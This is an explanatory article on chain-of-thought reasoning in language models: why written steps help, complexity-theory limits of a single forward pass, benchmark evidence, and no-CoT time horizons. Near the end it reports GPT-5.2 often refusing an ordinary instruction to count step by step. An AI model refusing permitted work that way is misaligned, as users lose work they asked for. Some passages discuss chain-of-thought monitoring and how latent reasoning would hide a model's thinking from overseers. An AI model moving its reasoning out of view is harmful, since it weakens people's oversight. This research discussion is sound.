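# Chain-of-thought reasoning in language models and the alternatives to it

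## What a chain of thought is and what is in dispute

A chain of thought (CoT) is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes out, as ordinary text, before it gives its final answer. For example, a model asked for the price of three books and two pens can reply with a number immediately, or it can first write out the cost of the books, then the cost of the pens, then the total. Models that write such steps get far more answers right on many hard problems, especially in mathematics, and the leading models of 2026 work this way.

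Researchers disagree about why the steps help and whether they need to be words. A network could in principle do the same work in its internal numbers without writing anything down, which researchers call latent reasoning. Some groups build such models because written steps are slow, while others want to keep the words because people can read them. Judging between these approaches requires knowing what happens inside a model when it writes a single word.

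### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has about 50,000. According to Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, software first splits the prompt into tokens, then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.

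The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions in the text into each position, and a feedforward module then transforms the numbers at each position separately. The result is again one list of numbers per position, the hidden state. Write h(ℓ, t) for the hidden state of position t after layer ℓ, and let h(0, t) be the embedding of the token at that position. Then

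h(ℓ, t) = F_ℓ( h(ℓ−1, 1), h(ℓ−1, 2), …, h(ℓ−1, t) )

where F_ℓ stands for everything that layer ℓ does. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the system picks one token, usually by sampling from those probabilities.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one next-token prediction. Its depth is the number of layer applications that must happen in sequence. A longer prompt does not add depth, because each layer processes all the positions in the prompt in parallel.

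To get a second new token, the system appends the first one to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. The sampled token is the only new input to each pass. The system also stores attention values for the earlier tokens in the KV cache, which Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, explains as a way to reuse earlier work at each step. But the network could recompute everything in the cache from the text.

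Information also moves through the cache only upwards, because each layer in the formula above draws only on the layer below it. If a result is first computed at layer 30 of one position, later positions can use it only from layer 31 upwards. The sampled token is the only thing that carries information from the top layer back to the bottom.

### What changes when the model writes a result down

If a model has to answer 17 × 24 − 139 immediately, and each number is a single token in its vocabulary, one forward pass must make the answer, 269, the most probable next token. Unless the model has some shortcut, it must compute the product, 408, in the hidden states of an intermediate layer and still have enough of its fixed number of layers left to subtract 139.

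If the model writes "17 × 24 = 408, 408 − 139 =" before the answer, the pass that produces 408 only has to multiply. The number then enters the next pass at the first layer, as an embedding, and a later pass can use every layer for the subtraction. *What is neuralese?*, an explainer from 2026, compares the text to a journal whose entries the model writes and then takes as input for another pass. The example shows the practical appeal of writing out steps, but not what a fixed depth rules out in theory.

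The example also shows why the effect is hard to explain. The written steps take up ten tokens, counting the comma and the signs, so the model runs eleven passes instead of one and does more computation. It also has the intermediate result, 408, written down to use in the next step. Finally, it has turned an unusual question into "408 − 139 =", a form much more common in school textbooks and therefore in training data. Any of these changes could account for an improvement in accuracy.

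Writing down intermediate results can also carry an error forward. If the model samples 418 instead of 408, the later passes use 418 and will probably arrive at 279, unless the model then checks its work.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Nye and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained transformers to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" on tasks such as adding long numbers and predicting the output of short programs. The models did much better than when they had to give the result directly. This approach needed training examples that included the steps.

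A year later, Wei and colleagues (2022) removed that requirement in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a handful of worked examples into the prompt and left the model itself unchanged. The accuracy of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), rose from about 18% to about 57% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Small models gained little or nothing. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) removed the examples too. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, and an OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems.

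In all this prompting work, the models drew on worked solutions that happened to be in their training text. Nobody had trained them to find chains that succeed. Developers train reasoning models to do this, mostly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes many chains for a problem with a checkable answer. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against tests. Training then makes the tokens of successful chains more probable and those of failed chains less probable, and the cycle repeats over many problems.

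OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company saw its first convincing results from this line of work in mid-2023, in a project named "RLSlow". OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1 with its weights and an account of the training, which gave outside researchers a strong reasoning model whose chains they could read in full.

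The chains produced by this training can include false starts, unlike the tidy worked solutions of 2022. In Raschka's example, a model looks for two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. It tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, goes back, and tries 3 and 7. Nobody has to write false starts into the training data, because rewarding correct final answers is enough to make checking and backtracking more common.

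In its basic form, RLVR scores only the final answer and does not reward steps for being true or readable. Pachocki considers this an advantage for oversight because, as long as nobody supervises the chain, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it. However, scoring only the answer also does not guarantee that each step contributes to the answer in the way it appears to.

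In late 2026, the leading models still write long chains of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning to produce "a long internal chain of thought" before they respond. When Astra came out in September, press reports said that its design applies some layers more than once, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) contrasted Astra with existing models, which write their ideas down in English. Raschka thinks the reports are probably right, but he calls Astra "still a reasoning model" because it writes intermediate steps like its predecessors. Astra does need fewer tokens than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to reach a given accuracy.

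### The case against written steps

The most concrete complaint is that a chain of thought takes a lot of time and memory to generate. A model can process a 10,000-token prompt in parallel, but it has to write a 10,000-token chain one token at a time, with a full forward pass for each. The user waits for all of them, and the cache grows with every token. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of latent reasoning, adds that many of these tokens contribute nothing to the reasoning. Words like "so" and "the" are there for grammar, but each takes the same forward pass as a word that matters.

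Another objection is that a token holds little information. Choosing one token out of 50,000 conveys at most about 16 bits, while the final hidden state of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers, or about 12,000 bits at 16 bits each. Sampling also discards the alternatives. If the model gives one next step a probability of 60% and another 40%, the text records only the one it samples. Shibo Hao, who helped build a model that feeds its hidden states (called continuous thoughts) back in as input, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning without words lets a model keep such uncertainties open until the end.

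The forecast scenario *AI 2027* makes this objection vividly in a passage quoted by *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*. The passage compares today's models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to write down every thought to keep track of it. This overstates the limitation, because later passes can use the cache to draw on the hidden states behind earlier tokens, including much that never reached the text. A later pass cannot feed an earlier pass's final hidden state into its first layer, but that is a narrower limitation than memory loss. The gap between 16 bits and 12,000 also doesn't measure how much a model loses, because those figures are capacities and not every bit of a hidden state is likely to be useful for the next step.

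Another claim is that language is the wrong medium for some reasoning. Chen and colleagues call this a semantic bottleneck and argue that human thought often involves continuous or blended ideas, such as the emotion of nostalgia, that are hard to put into exact words. This analogy with people is weak evidence that a model solving equations has the same problem, especially since tokens also include algebra and program code. Luke Zettlemoyer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington,-expressed doubt about reasoning in a continuous space when he spoke to Quanta Magazine. Models learn from text and have been extremely good at finding the patterns of reasoning in it, while a continuous space opens up many other possibilities, many of which may not help.

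Giving up written reasoning would also mean losing the chance to oversee models by reading their chains of thought, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called a new and fragile opportunity for safety. The paper has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Three questions that people run together

Researchers dispute whether the written steps cause the gains credited to them. In the arithmetic example, the model that showed its working also ran ten extra passes, which might have helped regardless of the tokens they produced. Researchers can test this by replacing the chain with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, or by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes. In reasoning models, reinforcement learning is another possible cause, since it may have improved the model in ways that have little to do with writing out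 steps.

A model may well use the 408 that it wrote and still have been able to reach 269 without it. Whether a model needs the written steps depends on the task and changes as models improve. Pachocki writes that a lot of capability comes from verbalized reasoning, but also that better pretraining, the initial training on text, has made models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models that predict text better before any reinforcement learning also reason better without a chain, and that some changes of architecture help too. One measure of this ability is the no-CoT time horizon, which is how long humans need for tasks that a model solves half the time without writing any steps.

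The length of a chain is a poor substitute for such a measurement. Raschka points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than GPT-5.6 Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance. The most likely reason is that the stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so has less to revisit. A shorter chain can result from the model doing more of its reasoning without writing it out, or from getting things right the first time.

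Another question is whether some other mechanism would do better, and the answer depends heavily on the measure used. A method can use fewer tokens but be less accurate, or do better on both measures but use more computation per token. Comparisons that give each method the same amount of computation therefore carry the most weight. In 2025 Quanta Magazine reported that two early latent-reasoning models were more efficient and reasoned better than standard ones. More than a year later, *What is neuralese?* said that the theoretical benefits of replacing the text with numbers "have not really been demonstrated or realized". The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the models in the first report were small (124 million and 3.5 billion parameters) and the second claim was about public models in general. Developers can also combine mechanisms, since, as Raschka notes, a model that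 repeats its layers can still write a chain of thought.

These questions are more independent than writers on the subject often assume. Written steps could be both effective and necessary in today's transformers and still work less well than a different design. They could also be unnecessary but still be the most efficient way to get the answer. Chen and colleagues conflate these questions when they discuss early work that gave models extra "thinking" tokens or trained them to do the steps internally. They conclude that the main benefit comes from computation inside the model, "independent of the explicit linguistic content". But a model that has learned to do without the words shows only that it doesn't need them for that task. A model that does write them may still rely on them to reach its answer.

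## Why writing steps lets a model compute more

A forward pass has the same depth however long the input is. If each step of a problem needs the result of the one before, a single pass should therefore be unable to solve the problem once it is long enough. Theorists have made this argument precise by comparing transformers with circuits, and they have used the same comparison to explain what written steps add.

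### One forward pass as a shallow circuit

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is how many must act one after another. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1), and each can take any number of inputs. Roughly, these are the problems that a very large number of simple processors can solve together in a fixed number of rounds.

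In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier proof that a single forward pass stays within TC0. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with input length. Running the model a few more times does not remove this limit because, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task*, any procedure with a constant number of passes is still a shallow circuit.

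TC0 includes adding and multiplying long numbers, finding a median, and deciding whether a string has an even number of ones. It probably excludes evaluating nested arithmetic expressions, solving systems of linear equations, and deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a network. These exclusions assume that TC0 differs from NC1, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

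Writing a token lets a model get around the limit set by its fixed number of layers, because the token goes back in at the first layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. Each new token adds another full stack of layers to the longest path through the computation.

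### A ball under five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the first. Move R shifts every cup one place to the right and moves the last cup to the front. Move S swaps the first two cups. Where is the ball after R S R R S R S R?

A model that writes down the ball's position after every move produces 2, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5. Each pass needs only the last position and the next move. With five positions and two possible moves, there are only ten cases to know, and later moves are no harder to work out than earlier ones.

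In a single pass, the model can't write down the ball's position after each move, but it can use fewer layers by combining neighbouring moves. For example, "R then S" sends positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 3, 4, 5, 2. A layer could work out all four pairs of neighbouring moves at the same time. A second round combines the four results into two, and a third combines those into a single rearrangement that sends 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 5, 3, 4, 2, 1. The ball ends in position 5, after three rounds instead of eight steps. A thousand moves would take ten rounds and a million would take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a model with a fixed number of layers will have too few for a long enough sequence.

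Some versions of the puzzle allow a shortcut. If every move were R, the order would not matter and the model could count the moves, which a shallow circuit can do. For general rearrangements of five objects, David Barrington proved in 1986 that the problem is as hard as anything in NC1. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no way of merging moves can reduce the number of rounds to a constant. Following one ball is no easier than working out the whole rearrangement, because a circuit that could follow one ball could be copied to follow all five positions in parallel.

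He and colleagues trained small transformers on a closely related puzzle with 60 possible rearrangements, so a guess had a 1-in-60 chance of being right. Models that wrote the running result after each move were right every time, for lists of up to 128 moves. Without a chain, accuracy collapsed at 16 moves for a model with two layers and at 64 moves for one with four, while a model with eight layers was still 89% accurate at 64 moves. The models without a chain had received the correct running result at every position during training, so a lack of feedback does not explain the collapse.

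The same experiment shows that a model can follow more than one move per layer in a single pass. With two layers, it could follow about 8 moves; with four, about 30; and with eight, about 110. This looks more like the merging trick than like step-by-step tracking.

Another possible explanation is that a model trained on chains does better simply because it is trained on more correct answers. To test this, Li and colleagues trained some models to predict the intermediate results at the earlier positions without letting them read those results back in. On rearrangements of five objects, these models mostly scored near 20%, the rate for guessing, and only the models with a chain solved the task well. On addition modulo 7, where order does not matter, the extra labels were enough for shallow models at moderate lengths. Reading the results back in therefore mattered where the theory predicts it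 should.

### How much a given number of steps adds

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of steps it writes. The table gives their results for an input of length n, assuming the usual conjectures of complexity theory.

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most the problems that need a logarithmic amount of memory, which still leaves out connectivity in directed networks |
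| About n | Everything that a finite-state machine can decide, including the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

The proof of the positive results uses a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, by generating one token per machine step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved along its tape. Attention adds up the past moves to find the current place on the tape, then retrieves the last symbol written there. The construction needs idealised attention and a slightly unusual form of normalisation, so it does not describe any commercial model.

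Li and colleagues offer an argument for why log n steps add so little. With an input of 1,024 tokens, a chain of ten yes-or-no tokens can take only 1,024 different forms. A wide, shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel, find the one in which every token follows correctly from those before it, and read off its answer. Only chains that grow faster than log n can escape this limit. In their own model of numerical precision, a transformer that takes logarithmically many steps stays inside TC0. With T steps, it can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing the output of one gate as each token.

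*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a transformer of fixed depth cannot directly evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve linear equations of every length unless its width grows faster than any power of the length (again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ). A model with five layers and a fixed width can do the arithmetic if it rewrites the expression one operation at a time. The paper uses arithmetic modulo a prime so that every number is a single token.

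Their experiments support this. Three-layer models trained on worked solutions were almost perfect, even on systems of five equations whose solutions ran to about 500 tokens. Models trained to answer directly did much worse, mostly scoring below 60%, even with five layers.

### How long a chain has to be

These constructions prove that a certain number of steps is enough. They don't establish whether a shorter chain could do the same job, which matters for compressing reasoning.

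*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies an idealised transformer in which each attention head reads exactly one position. It proves that the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input's length when the model computes parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even), the middle digit of a product, or the median. The chain must grow slightly faster than the number of links when the model decides whether a path connects two nodes.

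The proof for parity supposes that the chain is much shorter than the input. One can then set some of the input bits so that every attention head attends only to those bits, which determines every token of the chain and the final answer. Flipping any one of the many remaining bits changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model must get some inputs wrong.

Grade-school multiplication of two N-digit numbers takes about N² steps, far above this minimum. Amiri and colleagues found a chain of about N log N steps that uses the Fourier transform, so some chains can be shortened before they reach the minimum.

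*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a different idealisation. If the input is cut in two at any point, only a fixed number of bits, plus a fixed number of individually read tokens, can cross the cut during each pass. Under this rule, deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding matching triplets and searching networks all require a chain whose length grows at least in proportion to the input's length.

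A model following pointers through a list needs one token per hop, so a short route needs only a short chain of thought, however long the list is. In the list 3, 5, 4, 2, 1, for example, each entry gives the position to go to next. Starting from position 1, three hops lead to position 3, then 4, then 2, so the model needs three tokens.

The two idealisations lead to different results for basic problems. Parity needs a long chain according to Amiri and colleagues, but Tomlinson and colleagues count it as easy, because a single bit can carry the parity of everything before the cut. Tomlinson and colleagues count majority as hard, although a TC0 circuit can compute it with a single gate. Any claim that a problem "needs n steps" therefore depends on a simplified model of attention, and it is not obvious which simplification is closest to a real transformer.

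Tomlinson and colleagues found some evidence for their claim in tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When the model could reason, it was nearly perfect on their three hard problems, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the input. With reasoning off, its accuracy soon fell to chance as the input grew, though it still did well on easy problems such as finding the largest number. GPT-5.2 may not have needed all of those tokens, because it was also nearly perfect on the largest matching and network problems they tested when it wrote a visible chain limited to 200 words.

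### What a model can learn

Proving that suitable weights exist does not guarantee that training will find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge about their own constructions. He et al. saw this with a puzzle that has a shallow solution, so a single pass could in principle solve it at any length. At 128 moves, their models without a chain of thought got only a quarter of the answers right. The models had learned the part of the answer that does not depend on the order of the moves and were guessing among the four remaining possibilities.

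Written steps can also help a model learn, for reasons that have little to do with depth. In *Why Think Step by Step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) studied facts that never appear together in training. For example, one page may say which town a river runs through and another which province the town is in, while no page mentions both the river and the province. The researchers trained transformers on samples from networks of linked variables, showing only small groups of neighbouring variables at a time. They then asked about pairs the model had never seen together.

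Models that first generated the intermediate variables gave much better estimates. The paper proves why for a simple chain of variables. If the training data contain only neighbouring pairs, the best direct estimate for a distant pair ignores the given fact and uses only how common each answer is overall. Generating the intermediate variables first lets the model use only relationships it has seen. The advantage disappeared when the training data did not group related variables together. This explanation seems to fit many everyday questions better than circuit depth does, because they take only two or three steps but connect facts from different places.

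The clearest results on learning come from parity. Suppose the answer is the parity of 10 secret bits out of 100. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the 10 bits, and a model that has found nine of them still does no better than chance, so it gets almost no training signal that it is close. If the training data also include the parity of the first two secret bits, the model has only 4,950 pairs to consider, and each later step can add one more bit.

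Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that a one-layer transformer needs a very large number of updates to learn parity when it is trained only on final answers, using a gradient-based method with limited precision. One update is enough when the intermediate parities are training targets and the model receives the correct earlier steps as input. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, find a similar gap in the number of training examples needed, which grows exponentially without steps but only polynomially with them, even though the model can represent the answer in both cases.

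In these results the model has to learn which bits matter. Ordinary parity uses every bit, but Amiri and colleagues stress that it is hard to learn for another reason. They cite Hahn and Rofin (2024), who showed that a transformer can represent a function this sensitive to each input bit only with finely balanced weights, which training rarely reaches on long inputs. If the model writes the parity so far after each bit, the problem goes away because each step depends on only two bits. Sensitivity also affects multiplication. When Amiri and colleagues trained a small transformer to multiply 12-digit numbers without writing steps, it got the digits at both ends of the product right far more often than the middle ones, which depend on the most input digits.

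All of this assumes that somebody supplies the right steps. Reasoning models mostly have to find their own, with a reward only for the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) examines this for a task of following links through a network, which a single-layer transformer can solve if it writes the steps. Both direct routes and long, wasteful ones earn a high reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine which kind of route the model learns.

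### How far the proofs reach

Most of the impossibility results concern inputs that grow without limit, and the inputs can have to be very large before the results apply. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer needs at least on the order of √(n/(H·d·p)) written steps to apply a long series of functions. Here n is the number of possible values, H the number of attention heads, d the width of the hidden state and p the precision in bits. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads and a width of 768, so at 16 bits H·d·p is 147,456. Ignoring the constant factor, the formula gives more than one step only when n is greater than 147,456.

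Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a theorem for transformers with several layers that does not depend on the conjecture about TC0 and NC1, but it guarantees failure for L layers only if H·d·p is at most n raised to the power 2^(−4L). With two layers of GPT-2's width, n would need more than 1,300 digits for the theorem to apply. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) therefore treats the theorem as a conceptual explanation and not as a prediction about real models. The small transformers of He and colleagues, which failed at 16 or 64 moves, are better evidence that depth matters at practical lengths. But these results don't show how many steps a school mathematics problem takes, or whether a model with a hundred layers could do them all in one pass.

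The proofs also don't require the steps to be words. In the construction by Li and colleagues, the chain is a string of gate outputs that nobody could follow without the circuit diagram. In Feng and colleagues' proof for dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem by solving many smaller ones, the model's output vectors return as input without being converted to tokens. The argument requires only that results return for further processing as many times as the problem needs, and latent reasoning could meet that requirement too.

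Trained models also don't reliably carry out the chains that the theorems describe. He and colleagues gave the 60-way puzzle to Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with a full table of what every move does. The model could solve it by writing down the result of each move. With its complete chain of thought, it got 62% right with four moves and 29% with eight, and no Qwen3 model they tested got more than 7.5% right on longer lists. In the majority task, Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count the ones step by step in its visible answer. It often refused, or gave a wrong total without writing the steps.

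## Which tasks gain from written steps, and what models do without them

The circuit results suggest that written steps should matter most when a problem needs more dependent operations than a model can perform in one forward pass. Measurements by type of task are broadly consistent with this. But newer models do much more in a single pass, so the number of operations at which written steps start to matter is now much higher than when researchers first measured it.

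### Mathematics, logic and little else

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared prompting for a chain of thought with asking for the answer directly. Across those papers, chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without one.

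Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Written steps raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, but barely changed scores on commonsense and reading questions. They call a problem symbolic if it has a natural and widely accepted translation into a formal system. "12 × 4" has such a translation, but a question about where on a river you could fill an upright cup on a sunny day does not, even though the answer, a waterfall, takes some thought.

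The researchers also found that on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement from written steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Because the output counts, the equals sign partly identifies questions on which the model did a calculation, which makes it less useful for predicting which questions will benefit.

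Written steps also helped on some tasks outside mathematics. Of 182 pairings of a model with a dataset on knowledge, commonsense or informal reasoning, 59 showed a significant benefit under a strict statistical correction. Nearly half of those were on MMLU and its harder successor, where mathematics accounts for most of the gain. Many of the rest were on StrategyQA and MuSR, whose designers wrote the questions to need several steps.

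Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to see where a chain helps. A model first turned each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program for a word problem. It then either answered immediately from the plan or worked through it step by step. In a third condition, an ordinary program ran the plan. Most of the gain came from working through the plan rather than from having one, especially in mathematics, and the ordinary program beat the model in most settings. So the chains helped mainly by letting the model carry out operations and keep track of the results, as the theory would predict.

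These results are for models from 2024 that wrote steps because they were prompted to. The comparison also favours chains, because a chain uses more computation than a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues acknowledge this, so they do not count the 0.7-point gain on other tasks as a success for chains.

### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Written steps can also make models less accurate. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) tested models on tasks where psychologists had found that people do worse when they deliberate. In one, the model sees strings of letters generated by a hidden grammar and must judge whether new strings fit. On this task, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, was up to 36.3 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly. These are two different models, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

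*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a 2025 Wharton School report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, found that telling a reasoning model to think step by step added little or nothing to its accuracy and made it slower. Such a model already writes a chain without being told to, so the finding shows that the instruction has lost its value but is little evidence about the value of the chain itself. For models without built-in reasoning, the instruction still raised average accuracy a little, though it also caused errors on some questions that the models otherwise got right.

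More recent work finds mixed effects in reasoning models too. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, reports that extended thinking helped with questions that require inferring what a speaker wants beyond the literal words. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and on trick questions that depend on the scope of a phrase. The paper attributes these losses to the model sometimes abandoning a correct first answer after further deliberation.

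*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that longer reasoning is correlated with failure on theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what other people believe or intend. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that the length itself caused some of the failures, even if harder questions also draw longer chains. The models also tended to work backwards from the multiple-choice options, looking for a justification for each. They chose wrong options less often when they had to reason before comparing their answer with the options.

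This doesn't overturn the pattern Sprague and colleagues found, but a small average gain on "soft" questions can hide real gains and losses that mostly cancel out.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested how long symbolic problems can get with chains still helping. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river-crossing puzzle, and compared reasoning models with their closest non-reasoning counterparts, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

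On small puzzles, the models without long chains did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The reasoning models reached zero at larger puzzle sizes, but the paper concludes that they "ultimately encounter the same fundamental limitations".

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes that last step. It argues that the tests measured the ability to write out a very long answer rather than reasoning, and that models scored zero on some puzzles that had no solution. The unsolvable puzzles are river crossings with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three. The paper's acknowledgements credit Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.

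The Tower of Hanoi shows why the objection about length is a serious one. Moving N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks, 1,023 for ten and 4,095 for twelve. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, however large the puzzle, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.999 raised to the number of moves, or about 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. On a graph of scores against number of disks, this would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move stayed the same.

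This only partly excuses the failures. Shojaee and colleagues also reported that, near the point of collapse, the models began to spend fewer tokens on thinking, despite having room for more. The comment interprets this as a sign that the models had some awareness of their output limits. That is possible, but a model that stops because the answer looks too long has still failed to find a shorter way to express it. The safest conclusion is that these models could not reliably execute very long procedures in text. The data do not support a general claim about whether they could reason, especially since the length of a solution is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, needs many moves but follows a simple rule.

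Newer models can also solve larger puzzles without a chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a set of tests from September 2026, includes the Tower of London, a smaller relative of the Hanoi puzzle. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 37% of the problems and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved 70%. The problems are short, and Astra's success rate falls to half on those that take a person roughly 20 seconds, so the results don't show where today's models would fail if they could write out their steps.

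### The no-CoT time horizon

The size of a puzzle is hard to compare with the difficulty of a chemistry question, but both tasks can be measured by how long a person would need to do them. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, used this measure for easy competition mathematics. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, estimated how long a typical contestant would need for each problem.

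Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, extended the method to 43 benchmarks with more than 30,000 questions. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, and used prompts and restricted output formats to stop the models from writing reasoning before the answer. They had records of how long people took with pen, paper and a calculator for some questions, ran small trials for others, and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the times for the rest.

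For each model, they then fitted a curve to its success rate. If t is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where p(t) is the chance of success, H is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = H the chance is exactly one half.

GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled every 373 days. To check the human times, the researchers also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve it in eight attempts. By that measure, GPT-5.5 could do the equivalent of about 1,500 tokens of o3-mini's reasoning without writing anything, and the best models' horizons had doubled every 437 days.

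Both figures are rough. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, and the interval for GPT-5.5's horizon runs from under a minute to about an hour. Using only the questions with measured human times gives a similar doubling time, 349 days, but the upper end of its interval is more than five years. In the main analysis, almost all the tasks longer than half an hour come from a single benchmark, in which the model has to spot sabotage in a record of another model's actions. The trend still holds when any one benchmark is removed.

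A model with a three-minute horizon doesn't necessarily do three minutes' worth of human-style steps, because a person might spend most of that time remembering a formula that the model retrieves instantly. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall, so the horizon is an imperfect measure of reasoning. They also describe it as a lower bound, because a reasoning model may do worse than it could when forced to answer in an unfamiliar way.

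Ward and colleagues compare their trend with that of METR, a research organisation that measures the length of software tasks models can complete when they are free to write. That length doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as in Ward and colleagues' trend. The two trends were similar until GPT-4, and they conclude that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning. This is plausible, but the two suites contain different tasks, so the gap between the curves does not isolate the effect of written reasoning.

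### Where the 30-minute figure for Astra comes from

Reports circulated in September 2026 that Astra had a no-CoT horizon of 30 minutes, ten times GPT-5.5's. The number comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the model before release, and OpenAI published it in Astra's system card. The institute measured 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, on competition mathematics only. That increase is just over three doublings, or more than three years of progress at the earlier rate. The institute added that contamination might have inflated the estimate, meaning that Astra could have seen some of the problems or their solutions in training.

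The team behind the 43 benchmarks then ran Astra on 37 of them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and too few of the remaining tasks were long enough to show where it fails. On the short-answer tasks alone, the fitted curve dropped from 80% at one minute to 50% at two and a half hours. With a curve that flat, a small change in the scores moves the 50% point by hours.

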